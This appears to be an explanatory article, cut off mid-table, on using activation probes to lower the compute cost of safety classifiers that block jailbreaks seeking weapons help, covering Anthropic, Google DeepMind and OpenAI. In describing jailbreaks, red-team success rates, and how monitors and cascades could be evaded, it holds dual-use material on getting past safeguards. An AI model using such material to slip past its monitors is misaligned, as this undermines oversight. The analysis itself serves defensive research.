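# Activation probes and the cost of AI safety: is this the first measurable saving from interpretability research?

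## What a probe is, and what would count as a saving

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the internal numbers a language model produces while processing text and computes a score for some property of the text, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. People usually count probes as part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Probes have recently become part of working safety systems too. Anthropic, which develops Claude, and Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, have both published accounts of probes that screen conversations for misuse. Both companies report that probes do much of the screening that would otherwise require far more expensive classifiers.

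If those reports hold up, interpretability may have made AI safety measurably cheaper, perhaps for the first time. To judge that, we need some idea of how a probe works, what it replaces and what a safeguard normally costs.

### Activations and the linear probe

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model computes a list of numbers that represents the token in the context of the text before it. These numbers are the model's activations. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), has 62 layers and computes 5,376 activations per token at each layer, or about 333,000 per token in total. Few activations mean anything to a person on their own, but together they often vary roughly linearly with properties of the text,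 so a weighted sum of them can detect those properties.

A linear probe is such a weighted sum, turned into a score:

score = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1.

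To train the probe, developers label texts as harmful or harmless, run them through the language model and record the activations. An optimiser then adjusts w and b until harmful texts score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. The language model's parameters stay fixed, so training the probe does not change the model's answers. Developers then choose a threshold, and a score above it triggers an action such as blocking the answer or sending the conversation for a closer look.

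Developers must choose which layers to use. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) used a single layer from the middle of the model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, 2025) compared layers by cross-validation and chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) joined the activations of all layers into one long list and found that probes on fewer layers let more attacks through.

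Each label also applies to a whole conversation, while the formula gives a score at every token. The simplest remedy is to average the scores over all tokens, but this dilutes one harmful request inside a long harmless document and does not suit a system that must stop an answer halfway through. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged over a sliding window of 16 tokens during training, and weighted the training loss towards the places where the probe scored harm highest. Without that weighting, training would penalise the probe for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a conversation that later turns dangerous.

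Some activation probes are nonlinear. Kramár and colleagues tested probes with small neural networks and learned weightings of tokens. These are more complex than linear probes, but they still use activations that the model has already produced.

### Separate classifiers, false alarms and cascades

The usual alternative to a probe is a separate classifier, a second language model that takes the conversation as text and labels it harmful or harmless. A company can fine-tune a model for this by training it further on labelled examples, as Anthropic did with its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, or it can prompt an existing model to do the task, as Kramár and colleagues did with several versions of Gemini. Either way, the second model starts from the raw text and computes all its own activations. Kramár and colleagues point out that using a second model as capable as the first to monitor every conversation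 could double the cost of the service.

Probes and separate classifiers make the same two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless conversation that the safeguard flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, even a low rate of false positives produces many wrongful refusals. A 1% rate would produce 10,000 for every million harmless requests. When Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds, they gave a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. They gave much less weight to false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

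That standard is hard to meet with classifiers that use little compute. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. At a 1% false positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best separate classifier caught 55%. They concluded that neither probes nor most of the separate classifiers could be used alone where a false positive directly affects a user.

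A cascade avoids much of this problem. A first stage that uses little computation screens all conversations and passes only the suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more, which makes the final decision. A false positive in the first stage uses some extra computation, but no user notices it, so developers can set the first threshold low enough to catch most attacks. The share of traffic that goes on to the second stage is the escalation rate.

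Designs differ in what they escalate. Anthropic's system escalates every exchange whose probe score exceeds a threshold. The Gemini cascade has two thresholds. It uses the probe's result when the score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and calls a language model only for scores in between.

### The price per token

A probe adds little computation because the guarded model must already compute its activations to answer the user, so the only extra step is the weighted sum. This is true only for whoever runs the model. An outside auditor who sees only the text would have to run a large model to obtain activations, and McKenzie and colleagues state explicitly that their savings assume activations are available at no additional cost.

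Cunningham and colleagues give an example comparing the computation needed for a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B with that for a separate classifier, Gemma 3 4B. For a model with L layers and d activations per layer, the probe has L × d weights. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so the probe needs 2Ld operations per token. They set L at 46 and d at 4,096, which gives about 377,000 operations. A language model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token, so the classifier, with roughly 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many as the probe.

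However, the dimensions of 46 layers and a width of 4,096 are wrong. A user in a support thread on the model-hosting site Hugging Face quotes the model's configuration file, which gives 62 layers and a width of 5,376. A Google DeepMind paper, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), lists the same numbers. The 46 may be left over from the older Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers according to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), but that model's width is 4,608, which doesn't explain the 4,096. With the correct dimensions, the probe needs 2 × 62 × 5,376, or about 667,000 operations per token, and the ratio falls from 21,000 to about 12,000.

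The 8 billion is a round figure as well. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 3.2 billion parameters for the 4B model, excluding its vision component and its embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers. A text classifier that outputs one score only has to look tokens up in that table, so a stricter count would give 6.4 billion operations and a ratio of about 9,600. However, the 2N estimate leaves out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which would raise the count, especially in long conversations.

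None of this changes the paper's conclusion that a probe adds effectively no computation. By the same rule of thumb, running Gemma 3 27B takes about 54 billion operations per token. The 4B classifier would add 15% to that, and the corrected all-layer probe about 0.001%. A linear probe on one layer would need 11,000 operations, about 740,000 times fewer than the classifier. McKenzie and colleagues, whose probes use a single layer, calculate savings of six orders of magnitude from ratios of this size.

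### The price of a whole system

Those ratios say little about what a company saves once the probe is the first stage of a cascade. Let c1 be the cost of running the first stage on one conversation, c2 the cost of the second stage, and f the escalation rate. Every conversation incurs c1 and a fraction f also incurs c2, so the average cost is

C = c1 + f·c2

Running the second stage on everything would cost c2, so the cascade is cheaper by a factor of c2/(c1 + f·c2). This factor approaches 1/f as c1 shrinks towards zero, but never exceeds it. If the probe escalates a tenth of the traffic, the cascade is at most ten times cheaper, even if the probe is free.

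The table shows the effect using figures from Anthropic's cascades and from experiments by McKenzie and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from the formula, assuming the probe costs nothing.

| First stage | Escalation rate f | Cost, with second stage on everything = 1 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier cascade: a separate classifier at one-third of the second stage's cost | about 10% | 0.43 | 2.3-fold |
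| A free first stage at the same escalation rate | 10% | 0.10 | 10-fold |
| Anthropic's production probe | 5.5% | 0.055 | 18-fold |
| Probe of McKenzie and colleagues, ahead of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 0.40 | 2.5-fold |

In the earlier Anthropic cascade, the first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77% of the total, the same share Cunningham and colleagues report. A probe removes nearly all of that. The rest comes from the second stage, and only a lower escalation rate can reduce it.

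McKenzie and colleagues' results show the starkest contrast between the cost of a probe and the cost of the system that uses it. Their cascade matched a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B classifier while sending it only the 40% of cases in which the probe was least certain. The probe was around a million times cheaper than the alternatives, but the whole system was only 2.5 times cheaper. The correction to the Gemma figures also makes no practical difference to the overall saving. With 5.5% of cases escalated, the saving is 18-fold whether the probe costs 1/21,000 or 1/12,000 as much as the second stage.

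The formula treats f as a share of cost. If suspicious conversations run longer than average, 5.5% of conversations will account for more than 5.5% of the cost of running the second stage on all traffic, and the true ceiling will be lower. Developers can reduce f by raising the first threshold, but then more attacks will get through without reaching the second stage.

### What else a safeguard costs

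Computation is the easiest cost to measure. *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's announcement of its newer system, reports a compute overhead of 23.7% for the first version and about 1% for the new one. Compute overhead is the extra computation as a percentage of the computation needed to run the guarded model.

A safeguard can also delay answers, if it must finish its check before they appear, and refuse harmless requests. Anthropic says its first system raised such refusals by 0.38%, or about four in every thousand. A safeguard that saves computation may still not be worth using if it refuses more legitimate work.

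Labelled data costs money before the system handles any traffic. For the Gemini probes, cybersecurity experts curated and labelled the short attack prompts and the harmless lookalikes. McKenzie and colleagues kept this cost down by having OpenAI's GPT-4o write and label their training examples, and found that as few as 32 extra examples from the intended setting improved the probe noticeably. Anthropic's probe needed only about a quarter of the data that the company had prepared for its separate classifiers. Its labels came from an expensive classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, although the original labels worked about as well, according to the paper. Someone also has to anticipate each new kind of misuse before new training examples can be prepared for it.

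Engineering is the hardest cost to see from outside. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe on very long inputs, the activations no longer fitted in the memory of their accelerator chips. The machinery for moving them in and out raised the training cost 22-fold compared with short inputs. A company with heavy traffic can spread this one-off expense over so many requests that it hardly matters. For a small operator, it may outweigh the computation saved. None of the three papers gives a total in money, so they don't show how much traffic an operator needs before a probe saves money overall.

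### Three tests for a saving

A claim that probes have made safety cheaper is easy to make and needs some discipline. Three conditions seem reasonable.

1. Both prices are known, at comparable protection.
2. The figure comes from real traffic.
3. The saving can be traced to reading activations, and not to other changes made at the same time.

Comparable protection matters because a weak safeguard nearly always costs less than a strong one. McKenzie and colleagues' probes performed about as well as separate classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters, so the probes' cost should be compared with the cost of those classifiers. Comparing it with the cost of a stronger 70-billion-parameter classifier would inflate the saving.

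Real traffic matters because the escalation rate depends on what people send. McKenzie and colleagues built their test sets so that half of the examples were high-stakes, which is sensible for measuring accuracy but doesn't help a company much in estimating its bill. On test data, Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade with a probe could beat their small separate classifier at a hundredth of its cost. But the production version, which used the same kind of classifier as its second stage, escalated 5.5% of traffic, so its saving over that classifier could be at most 1/f, or 18-fold.

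Tracing the cause is the hardest of the three conditions to meet, because companies rarely change one thing at a time. Anthropic's headline figure is a 40-fold reduction against an older classifier, which is well above the 18-fold ceiling, so the probe cannot account for all of it. A fair comparison would change only the first stage and keep the second-stage model, the software and the level of protection the same.

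A probe could pass all three tests even if most interpretability research contributed little to it, because the field includes quite different activities. Probing tests whether some property, such as harmful intent, can be recovered from a model's activations. It needs labelled examples and doesn't explain how the model computed anything. Circuits research tries to explain a network's behaviour by tracing how its internal parts produce it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features out of a very large set, in the hope that people can interpret each feature. It learns the features without labels, and researchers can then train a classifier on them, known as an SAE probe. McKenzie and colleagues considered SAEs for monitoring but chose ordinary probes, citing doubts about the reliability of SAEs. An ordinary linear probe needs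 neither a traced circuit nor an SAE, so any money it saves is not automatically a return on circuits or SAE research.

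## The price of separate classifiers, and Anthropic's first comparison with probes

Probes were meant to cut the cost of a defence that Anthropic published in January 2025. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse. They worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon would need help with many steps, and a universal jailbreak would get the model to help with all of them.

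### What the first classifiers cost

The defence consists of two separate classifiers. An input classifier checks the user's whole prompt. An output classifier estimates, at every token the model writes, whether the full answer will be harmful, so the system can stop the answer before it is finished.

The classifiers are called "constitutional" because their training data comes from a constitution, a list of rules the team wrote in ordinary language to sort content into permitted and restricted categories. The one for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts purifying controlled chemicals. A language model trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse generated questions and answers for each category. The team translated and paraphrased these examples, wrapped some of them in known jailbreaks, and added harmless text from other sources. If a new threat appears,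 developers can edit the rules and generate new data without collecting examples by hand.

The prototype used classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself. Paid attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it without finding a universal jailbreak, but it was far too strict, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

For the next version, the team switched to a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, expanded the list of harmless categories and recalibrated the thresholds. On automatically generated attacks about chemical weapons, this version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The 4.4% figure comes from Anthropic's later announcement; the paper gives only "less than 5%". The announcement also mentions a bug bounty programme that turned up one universal jailbreak. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points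 on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and the compute overhead was 23.7%.

The 23.7% is an estimate based on list prices. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, counted the tokens and multiplied them by what Anthropic charges outside developers for each model. They assumed that reprocessing the classifiers' fixed instructions cost nothing and, for simplicity, that the output classifier checked each answer once, when it was complete. List prices include Anthropic's margin, so the figure matches the true compute overhead only if the margins on Haiku and Sonnet are similar.

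The input classifier accounts for about 97% of the safeguard's cost, because both classifiers use Haiku and the average exchange had about 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. A cheaper way to screen prompts would therefore remove most of that cost, even if the output classifier stayed the same.

A smaller classifier costs less to run but gives weaker protection. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from five sizes of Claude 3 Sonnet and found that the larger ones were consistently more robust. They also mentioned that their training data could be used for linear probes, but at the time they thought it unclear whether methods based on a model's internals could protect against universal jailbreaks as well as separate classifiers do.

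### OpenAI's cascade without activations

OpenAI reduced the cost of screening differently, with a two-tier monitor for biological threats described in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The first tier is a fast classifier that decides only whether text is about biology. If it is, the text goes to a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in writing before giving its answer. The reasoning model assigns the text to a category in a detailed list of biological threats, and the category determines whether the user may see the text. The monitor covers user messages, calls to external tools and final answers. It runs on all traffic for ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI later used the same monitor for two of its GPT-5 models.

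This is a cascade of the kind described in the previous section, with a topic filter where Anthropic later put a probe. On test data that resembled production traffic, the topic filter caught 96% of biology-related content, and 73.7% of what it flagged was about biology. It therefore escalates about 1.3 items for every one that concerns biology (0.96/0.737). The system card does not give the share of traffic that concerns biology. If that share were 5%, the escalation rate would be about 6.5%, and the monitor could be up to 15 times cheaper than running the reasoning model on everything.

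A topic filter escalates a student's question about cell division along with a request for help with a pathogen. A detector of harmful intent could in principle escalate far less, but recognising biology is easier than recognising malice, and an attacker has to disguise the whole subject to get past a topic filter. The reasoning model has the harder task of deciding which escalated content is dangerous. It caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test set, but about a third of what it flagged there was not dangerous, and OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor will sometimes block safe uses.

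The reasoning model can also use a lot of compute, even behind a filter. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. That figure covers more than biology, because OpenAI uses the same tool to check generated images and video. It is also a share of total compute, whereas Anthropic's 23.7% is relative to the guarded model's compute alone. If the other 84% all went to running the guarded models, OpenAI's figure would correspond to an overhead of about 19%, not far below Anthropic's.

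OpenAI has since started using activations too. In August 2026, it described a new monitoring system for its agents that runs activation classifiers on every token and escalates suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. In September, it reported that it had added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6. The 2025 biology monitor is still a useful comparison because any savings came from the cascade alone.

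### A common test for probes and separate classifiers

Anthropic's attempt to reduce the cost of separate classifiers began with a 2025 study on its Alignment Science Blog. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, tested whether computations the guarded model already performs could replace some of a separate classifier's work. Hoagy Cunningham and his co-author Jerry Wei later led the work on probes and two-stage classifiers for Anthropic's production system, according to the contributions listed in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

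The training data came from an early version of the constitutional dataset. It contained about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about building bioweapons and half harmless. The team tested the resulting classifiers on two sets of harmful prompts:

- about 4,000 prompts made from a fixed list of dangerous biology questions, disguised with ciphers, translations and similar tricks, some of which did not occur in the training data
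- about 2,500 prompts that red-teamers, people invited to attack a system to find its weaknesses, had written while testing the first Constitutional Classifiers, and that had drawn a harmful answer from the guarded model

The harmless test prompts included OR-Bench, a public collection of acceptable requests, many of which look harmful. The researchers therefore expected far more false positives than on ordinary traffic.

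For comparison, the team trained four smaller models in the Claude 3 Sonnet family, labelled XS, S, M and L, as separate classifiers on the same data. The largest model in the family, XL, served as the guarded model.

The study measures accuracy with a statistic called log-space AUROC. An ordinary AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate (the share of harmful prompts caught) against the false positive rate. Nine-tenths of that curve's horizontal axis covers false positive rates above 10%, which no company could accept in a product. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore used only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and put them on a logarithmic scale. Apart from a constant factor, the statistic is

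A = ∫ TPR d(log FPR), for FPR from 0.001 to 0.1

The range from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. The researchers found the true positive rate at any single threshold too noisy, though it would have been easier to interpret.

### Mean, moving-average and suffix probes

The study tested three linear probes, which differ in how they turn the activations of many tokens into one score. Let h_t be the activations at token t, and T the number of tokens in the prompt.

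The mean probe averages the activations over the whole prompt before it computes a score:

score = σ(w·h̄ + b), where h̄ = (h_1 + … + h_T)/T

The moving-average probe trains in the same way, but at test time it computes a score for every token and keeps a running average in which the newest token has half the weight:

s_t = σ(w·h_t)

m_t = 0.5·s_t + 0.5·m_(t−1), with m_0 = 0

score = the largest m_t in the prompt

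Suppose a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains a 10-token request for help with a bioweapon. If b is zero and w·h is 3 at the dangerous tokens and −3 everywhere else, the token scores are about 0.95 and 0.05. The mean probe's weighted sum is −2.94, which gives the prompt a score of 0.050, barely above the 0.047 it would get with no dangerous tokens. The moving average climbs to 0.90 after four dangerous tokens and to 0.95 by the tenth. Its drawback is that one harmless token with a score of 0.95 can lift it to 0.50.

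The suffix probe works differently. The system adds a passage to the end of the prompt that asks whether the conversation contains harmful biological information, and the probe uses only the activations at the final token:

score = σ(w·h_T + b)

To answer the question, the guarded model has to gather the relevant information at that last token, where the probe can read it. The guarded model also has to process the added passage, so this probe takes more compute than the other two.

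### One retrained layer

The team also tried a method between a probe and a separate classifier. They copied the guarded model's final layer and retrained the copy to answer the suffix question with "harmful" or "not". The copy takes its input from the layers below, which have already run to produce the user's answer. The original final layer stays in place, so the model's answers to users don't change.

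This saves computation for the same reason a probe does, but it is not strictly an activation probe, because a full layer has many more parameters and can combine information from different tokens.

The next table lists the assumed costs together with the results.

| Classifier | Assumed overhead | Purely illustrative? | Detection on the test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | yes | worse than XS |
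| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | yes | between S and M |
| Suffix probe | 3% | no | about the same as the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | yes | about the same as L |
| XS, separate classifier | 0.6% | no | weakest of the separate classifiers |
| S, separate classifier | 2% | no | below the moving-average probe |
| M, separate classifier | 9% | no | above the moving-average probe |
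| L, separate classifier | 25% | no | best of the four smaller models |

The true costs depend on details of Claude's architecture that Anthropic keeps confidential for commercial reasons. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore mark the figures for the mean probe, the moving-average probe and the retrained layer as illustrative. They call the whole table heuristic, and the other figures are also approximate.

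The 0.1% for a probe is probably much too high. By the arithmetic in the previous section, a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B adds about 0.001%. The 4.25% is harder to check. It could be 3% for the added passage plus 1.25% for one layer out of 80, but the paper gives no breakdown.

### The best method was not a probe

The retrained layer performed about as well as L at roughly a sixth of the assumed cost. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve performance further. The moving-average probe cost much less than the retrained layer, but it only performed as well as a much weaker classifier.

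That limits the saving that can be credited to the probe. At comparable protection, it replaces a separate classifier that uses somewhere between 2% and 9% as much compute as the guarded model. The probe uses 0.1%, so the saving relative to S and M is 20-fold to 90-fold on the illustrative figures. Comparing it with L, which uses 25%, would give a 250-fold saving, but L catches more attacks. The operator saves about 2 to 9 percentage points of overhead, which is welcome but well short of the whole 23.7%.

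The mean and moving-average probes use the same training method and cost about the same. Yet one did worse than the smallest language model in the study, while the other beat a model assumed to cost more than three times as much as the smallest. Much of a probe's value evidently depends on how developers combine its scores, which has little to do with understanding the model's internals.

The retrained layer did about as well as L on the test sets, which contained unfamiliar attacks. This result was more surprising because, on data like its training set, the layer's errors were about as large as those of much smaller classifiers that did far worse on the test sets. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the representations of a larger model help a classifier generalise. If so, reusing activations gives an operator some of the benefit of a very large classifier without the expense of running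 one.

### A cascade worked through

The study then put each of the cheaper methods in front of a classifier fine-tuned from XL, the most expensive model. This second stage costs as much to run as the guarded model, so applying it to every prompt would add 100% overhead. The cost calculation uses the cascade formula from the previous section and counts only harmless prompts in the escalation rate, on the assumption that harmful ones are a negligible share of real traffic.

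If the guarded model uses 1 unit of compute on each of 1,000 harmless prompts, running the XL classifier on all of them would use another 1,000 units. The moving-average probe uses 0.001 units per prompt, or 1 unit in total. If it escalates 5% of the prompts, the XL classifier runs on 50 of them and uses another 50 units. The cascade therefore uses 51 units, an overhead of 5.1%, which is about one-twentieth of what the XL classifier would use alone.

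Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report that the moving-average probe and the retrained layer could each cut the cost more than tenfold in this way without a significant loss of accuracy. In some settings, the cascade did slightly better than the XL classifier alone. The two stages tend to make different mistakes, so the first stage screened out more of the second stage's false positives than of its correct detections.

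Which first stage is best depends on the budget. From the assumed overheads, one can calculate the highest escalation rate that each option allows:

| First stage | Its own overhead | Highest escalation rate for a 10% total | Highest escalation rate for a 5% total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | 9.9% | 4.9% |
| XS | 0.6% | 9.4% | 4.4% |
| S | 2% | 8% | 3% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | 7% | 2% |
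| One retrained layer | 4.25% | 5.75% | 0.75% |
| M | 9% | 1% | over budget |
| L | 25% | over budget | over budget |

With a total overhead of 10%, the retrained layer can still send more than one prompt in twenty to the second stage, and its better accuracy makes up for the extra compute it uses. With a total of 5%, it leaves almost no compute for the second stage. This explains why the moving-average probe was the best choice in Anthropic's comparison for overheads below 5%.

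The tenfold figure, however, is measured against a 100% overhead, which Anthropic's first system never had. That system's overhead was 23.7%, so a cascade with an overhead of 5.1% would reduce it by a factor of less than five. Even this comparison is rough, because the 23.7% is based on list prices and includes the output classifier.

Much of the saving also comes from the cascade itself. If S were the first stage and also escalated 5%, the total cost would be 7% of the XL classifier's, or about 14 times cheaper, without using activations. The probe improves this to about 20 times. It is also somewhat more accurate than S, so it might reach the same protection with fewer escalations. However, OpenAI's monitor is also a cascade, and its first stage is an ordinary classifier.

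### How much of this would survive in production?

The study is good at showing how reusing activations contributed to the saving, because the classifiers had the same training data and came from the same model family, and every cascade used the same second stage. According to the paper, however, longer training or distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, might make small separate classifiers more competitive.

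The evidence on overhead and protection is mixed. The probe's overhead figure is illustrative, but this hardly matters because any plausible value is far below the 2% for S. The retrained layer's overhead figure is also illustrative, and this matters more because the layer's advantage over the moving-average probe within a given budget depends on it.

Whether the protection was comparable is less certain. The red-teamers had attacked models from the Claude 3.5 series and didn't know about these probes, which ran on Claude 3 Sonnet, so nobody had tried to fool the probes directly. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes might hold up worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is manipulating. A cascade adds another weakness, because a prompt that gets past the first stage never reaches the stronger classifier. The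 researchers considered tests against such attacks necessary before any deployment.

The classifiers in the study also check only prompts. This makes sense in terms of cost, since input tokens far outnumber output tokens, but it leaves out the protection that comes from checking answers. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of red-team prompts against their prototype, about 14% succeeded against the model's safety training alone. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. A system that checks only prompts could let through several times as many attacks as one that also checks answers.

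The study reports no figures from live traffic, so it does not meet that condition for a measured saving. Its escalation rates come from fixed test sets with unusually many borderline requests. Ordinary users send fewer of those, so the cascade would be cheaper in production. But a company that lowered the first threshold to guard against attackers who adapt to the probe would lose some of the saving.

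## Anthropic's production system: where a 40-fold reduction came from

In January 2026, Anthropic published figures from live traffic, which its 2025 study had lacked. Cunningham and colleagues placed a linear probe in front of a separate classifier and ran the combination on a month of conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They calculated that the combination needed about one-fortieth of the compute of an older Anthropic safeguard.

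However, the probe was one of several changes between the old safeguard and the new one. Anthropic also moved to newer classifier models, reworked its software and adopted a cascade. The paper gives enough intermediate results to estimate how much each change saved.

### Four safeguards

All four designs in the paper are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The last-generation pair, the oldest of the four, is much like the system of Sharma and colleagues.

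In that pair, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku checks the prompt, and a smaller internal model checks the answer without access to the prompt. Further testing showed that the pair could miss harmful answers whose meaning depends on the prompt.

Anthropic therefore built an exchange classifier, which judges an answer together with its prompt. It checks the prompt first, then rechecks the conversation every few tokens as the answer grows. It stores its earlier computations so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole prompt each time. The exchange classifier uses 50% more compute than the last-generation pair of classifiers, because a Haiku-sized model now checks the answers too.

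To reduce computation, Anthropic split the work between two exchange classifiers. In this text-only cascade, an internal model about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5 screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. The final design, the probe cascade, replaces the smaller model with a linear probe and escalates about 5.5% of traffic.

| Safeguard | Guarded model | Relative compute overhead | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusal rate |
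|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-generation pair | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Text-only cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe cascade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The overhead column is an index with the last-generation pair at 100. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

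The 40-fold figure compares the probe cascade with the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four (150/3.5 is about 43, which the paper rounds to 40). The reduction is 29-fold compared with the last-generation pair.

### Training a probe to judge unfinished answers

At each token t, the probe computes a weighted sum of the activations from every layer:

z_t = W·ψ_t + b

Here ψ_t is the joined list of activations, and z_t is called a logit. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%.

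The 16-token window that Cunningham and colleagues use in training keeps one odd token from raising a false alarm in a harmless text:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15))/16

In use, the system keeps an exponential moving average instead of a sliding window, so it stores only one number between tokens rather than the last 16 scores.

Labels that cover a whole exchange cause a harder problem. Suppose two conversations start with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout that paragraph, because the same words appear under both labels. The softmax-weighted loss avoids this:

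loss = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))

w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ)

Both sums run from the 16th token onwards. The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong probability. With p = σ(z̄_t), it is −log p for a harmful exchange and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. The weights w_t add up to 1 and are largest where the probe's logit is highest. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on those positions, and Anthropic set it to 1.

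For example, a harmful exchange might have 100 positions at a smoothed logit of −4, followed by 20 at +4. The probe has done well, because its score stayed low during the opening and rose when the danger appeared. A plain average of the penalties would still give a loss of 3.35, nearly all of it from the opening. Softmax weighting reduces the opening's share of the total weight to less than 0.2% and the loss to 0.02.

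If the same exchange is harmless, the 20 high-scoring positions are a false alarm. The plain average gives a loss of only 0.68, because the 100 correct positions dilute the mistake, but the weighted loss is 4.01. This weighting suits a system that stops an answer at the first alarm, because one confident mistake blocks the rest of the answer. Giving extra weight to confident "harmless" scores as well as confident "harmful" ones would not work, because it would again penalise the probe for confidently calling the opening of a harmful exchange harmless.

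The labels can also be soft, meaning they lie between 0 and 1. Anthropic took soft labels from its large Sonnet 4 classifier, each giving the probability that an exchange was harmful.

Training the probes was efficient once the engineers stopped saving activations. Moving activations out of the accelerator's fast memory took far longer than computing them again, so the team recomputed them during training and tried several probe variants on each batch.

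### What the probe contributes to the final decision

Cunningham and colleagues tested their choices on about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared how many attacks got through.

The probe for this test used activations from Claude Sonnet 4. When it used all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Smoothing and softmax weighting each helped, and combining them worked best. A window of around 16 tokens worked well, while shorter and much longer windows let more attacks through. The team also tried two losses based on the highest score so far, an approach from the original Constitutional Classifiers, but both did worse than the weighted loss.

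The finished probe stopped more attacks than the small internal model that served as the first stage of the text-only cascade, and almost as many as the Haiku 4.5 classifier. It flagged more harmless scientific requests, however. That matters little in a first stage, where a false alarm only triggers a second check, but the probe also has a say in the final decision. For escalated exchanges, the production system combines both logits:

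z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

If the probe gives a logit of 2 and the classifier gives −4, for example, the combined logit is −0.7. The classifier outweighs the probe here only because its logit is much further from zero.

Combining the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two separate classifiers, which costs more. This is probably because the errors of the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier are more independent of each other. On the red-team exchanges, their rankings from least to most suspicious agreed less closely than those of the two separate classifiers.

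The researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the same exchanges on which they measured the result, which would normally exaggerate the benefit. Equal weights did nearly as well, so the exaggeration is probably small. It is less clear why the errors differ, because the probe uses both a different method and a larger model's activations, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

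### Splitting the 40-fold reduction

Anthropic achieved a large part of the cost reduction in *Constitutional Classifiers++* before it added a probe. The full system, which combines a probe with classifiers, did reduce cost dramatically. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research papers, highlighted it together with Google DeepMind's work as evidence that such combinations can do so.

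| Change | Overhead before | Overhead after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer classifiers, better software and a text-only cascade | 150 | 27.8 | 5.4-fold |
| Free probe replaces the first-stage model | 27.8 | 6.4 | 4.3-fold |
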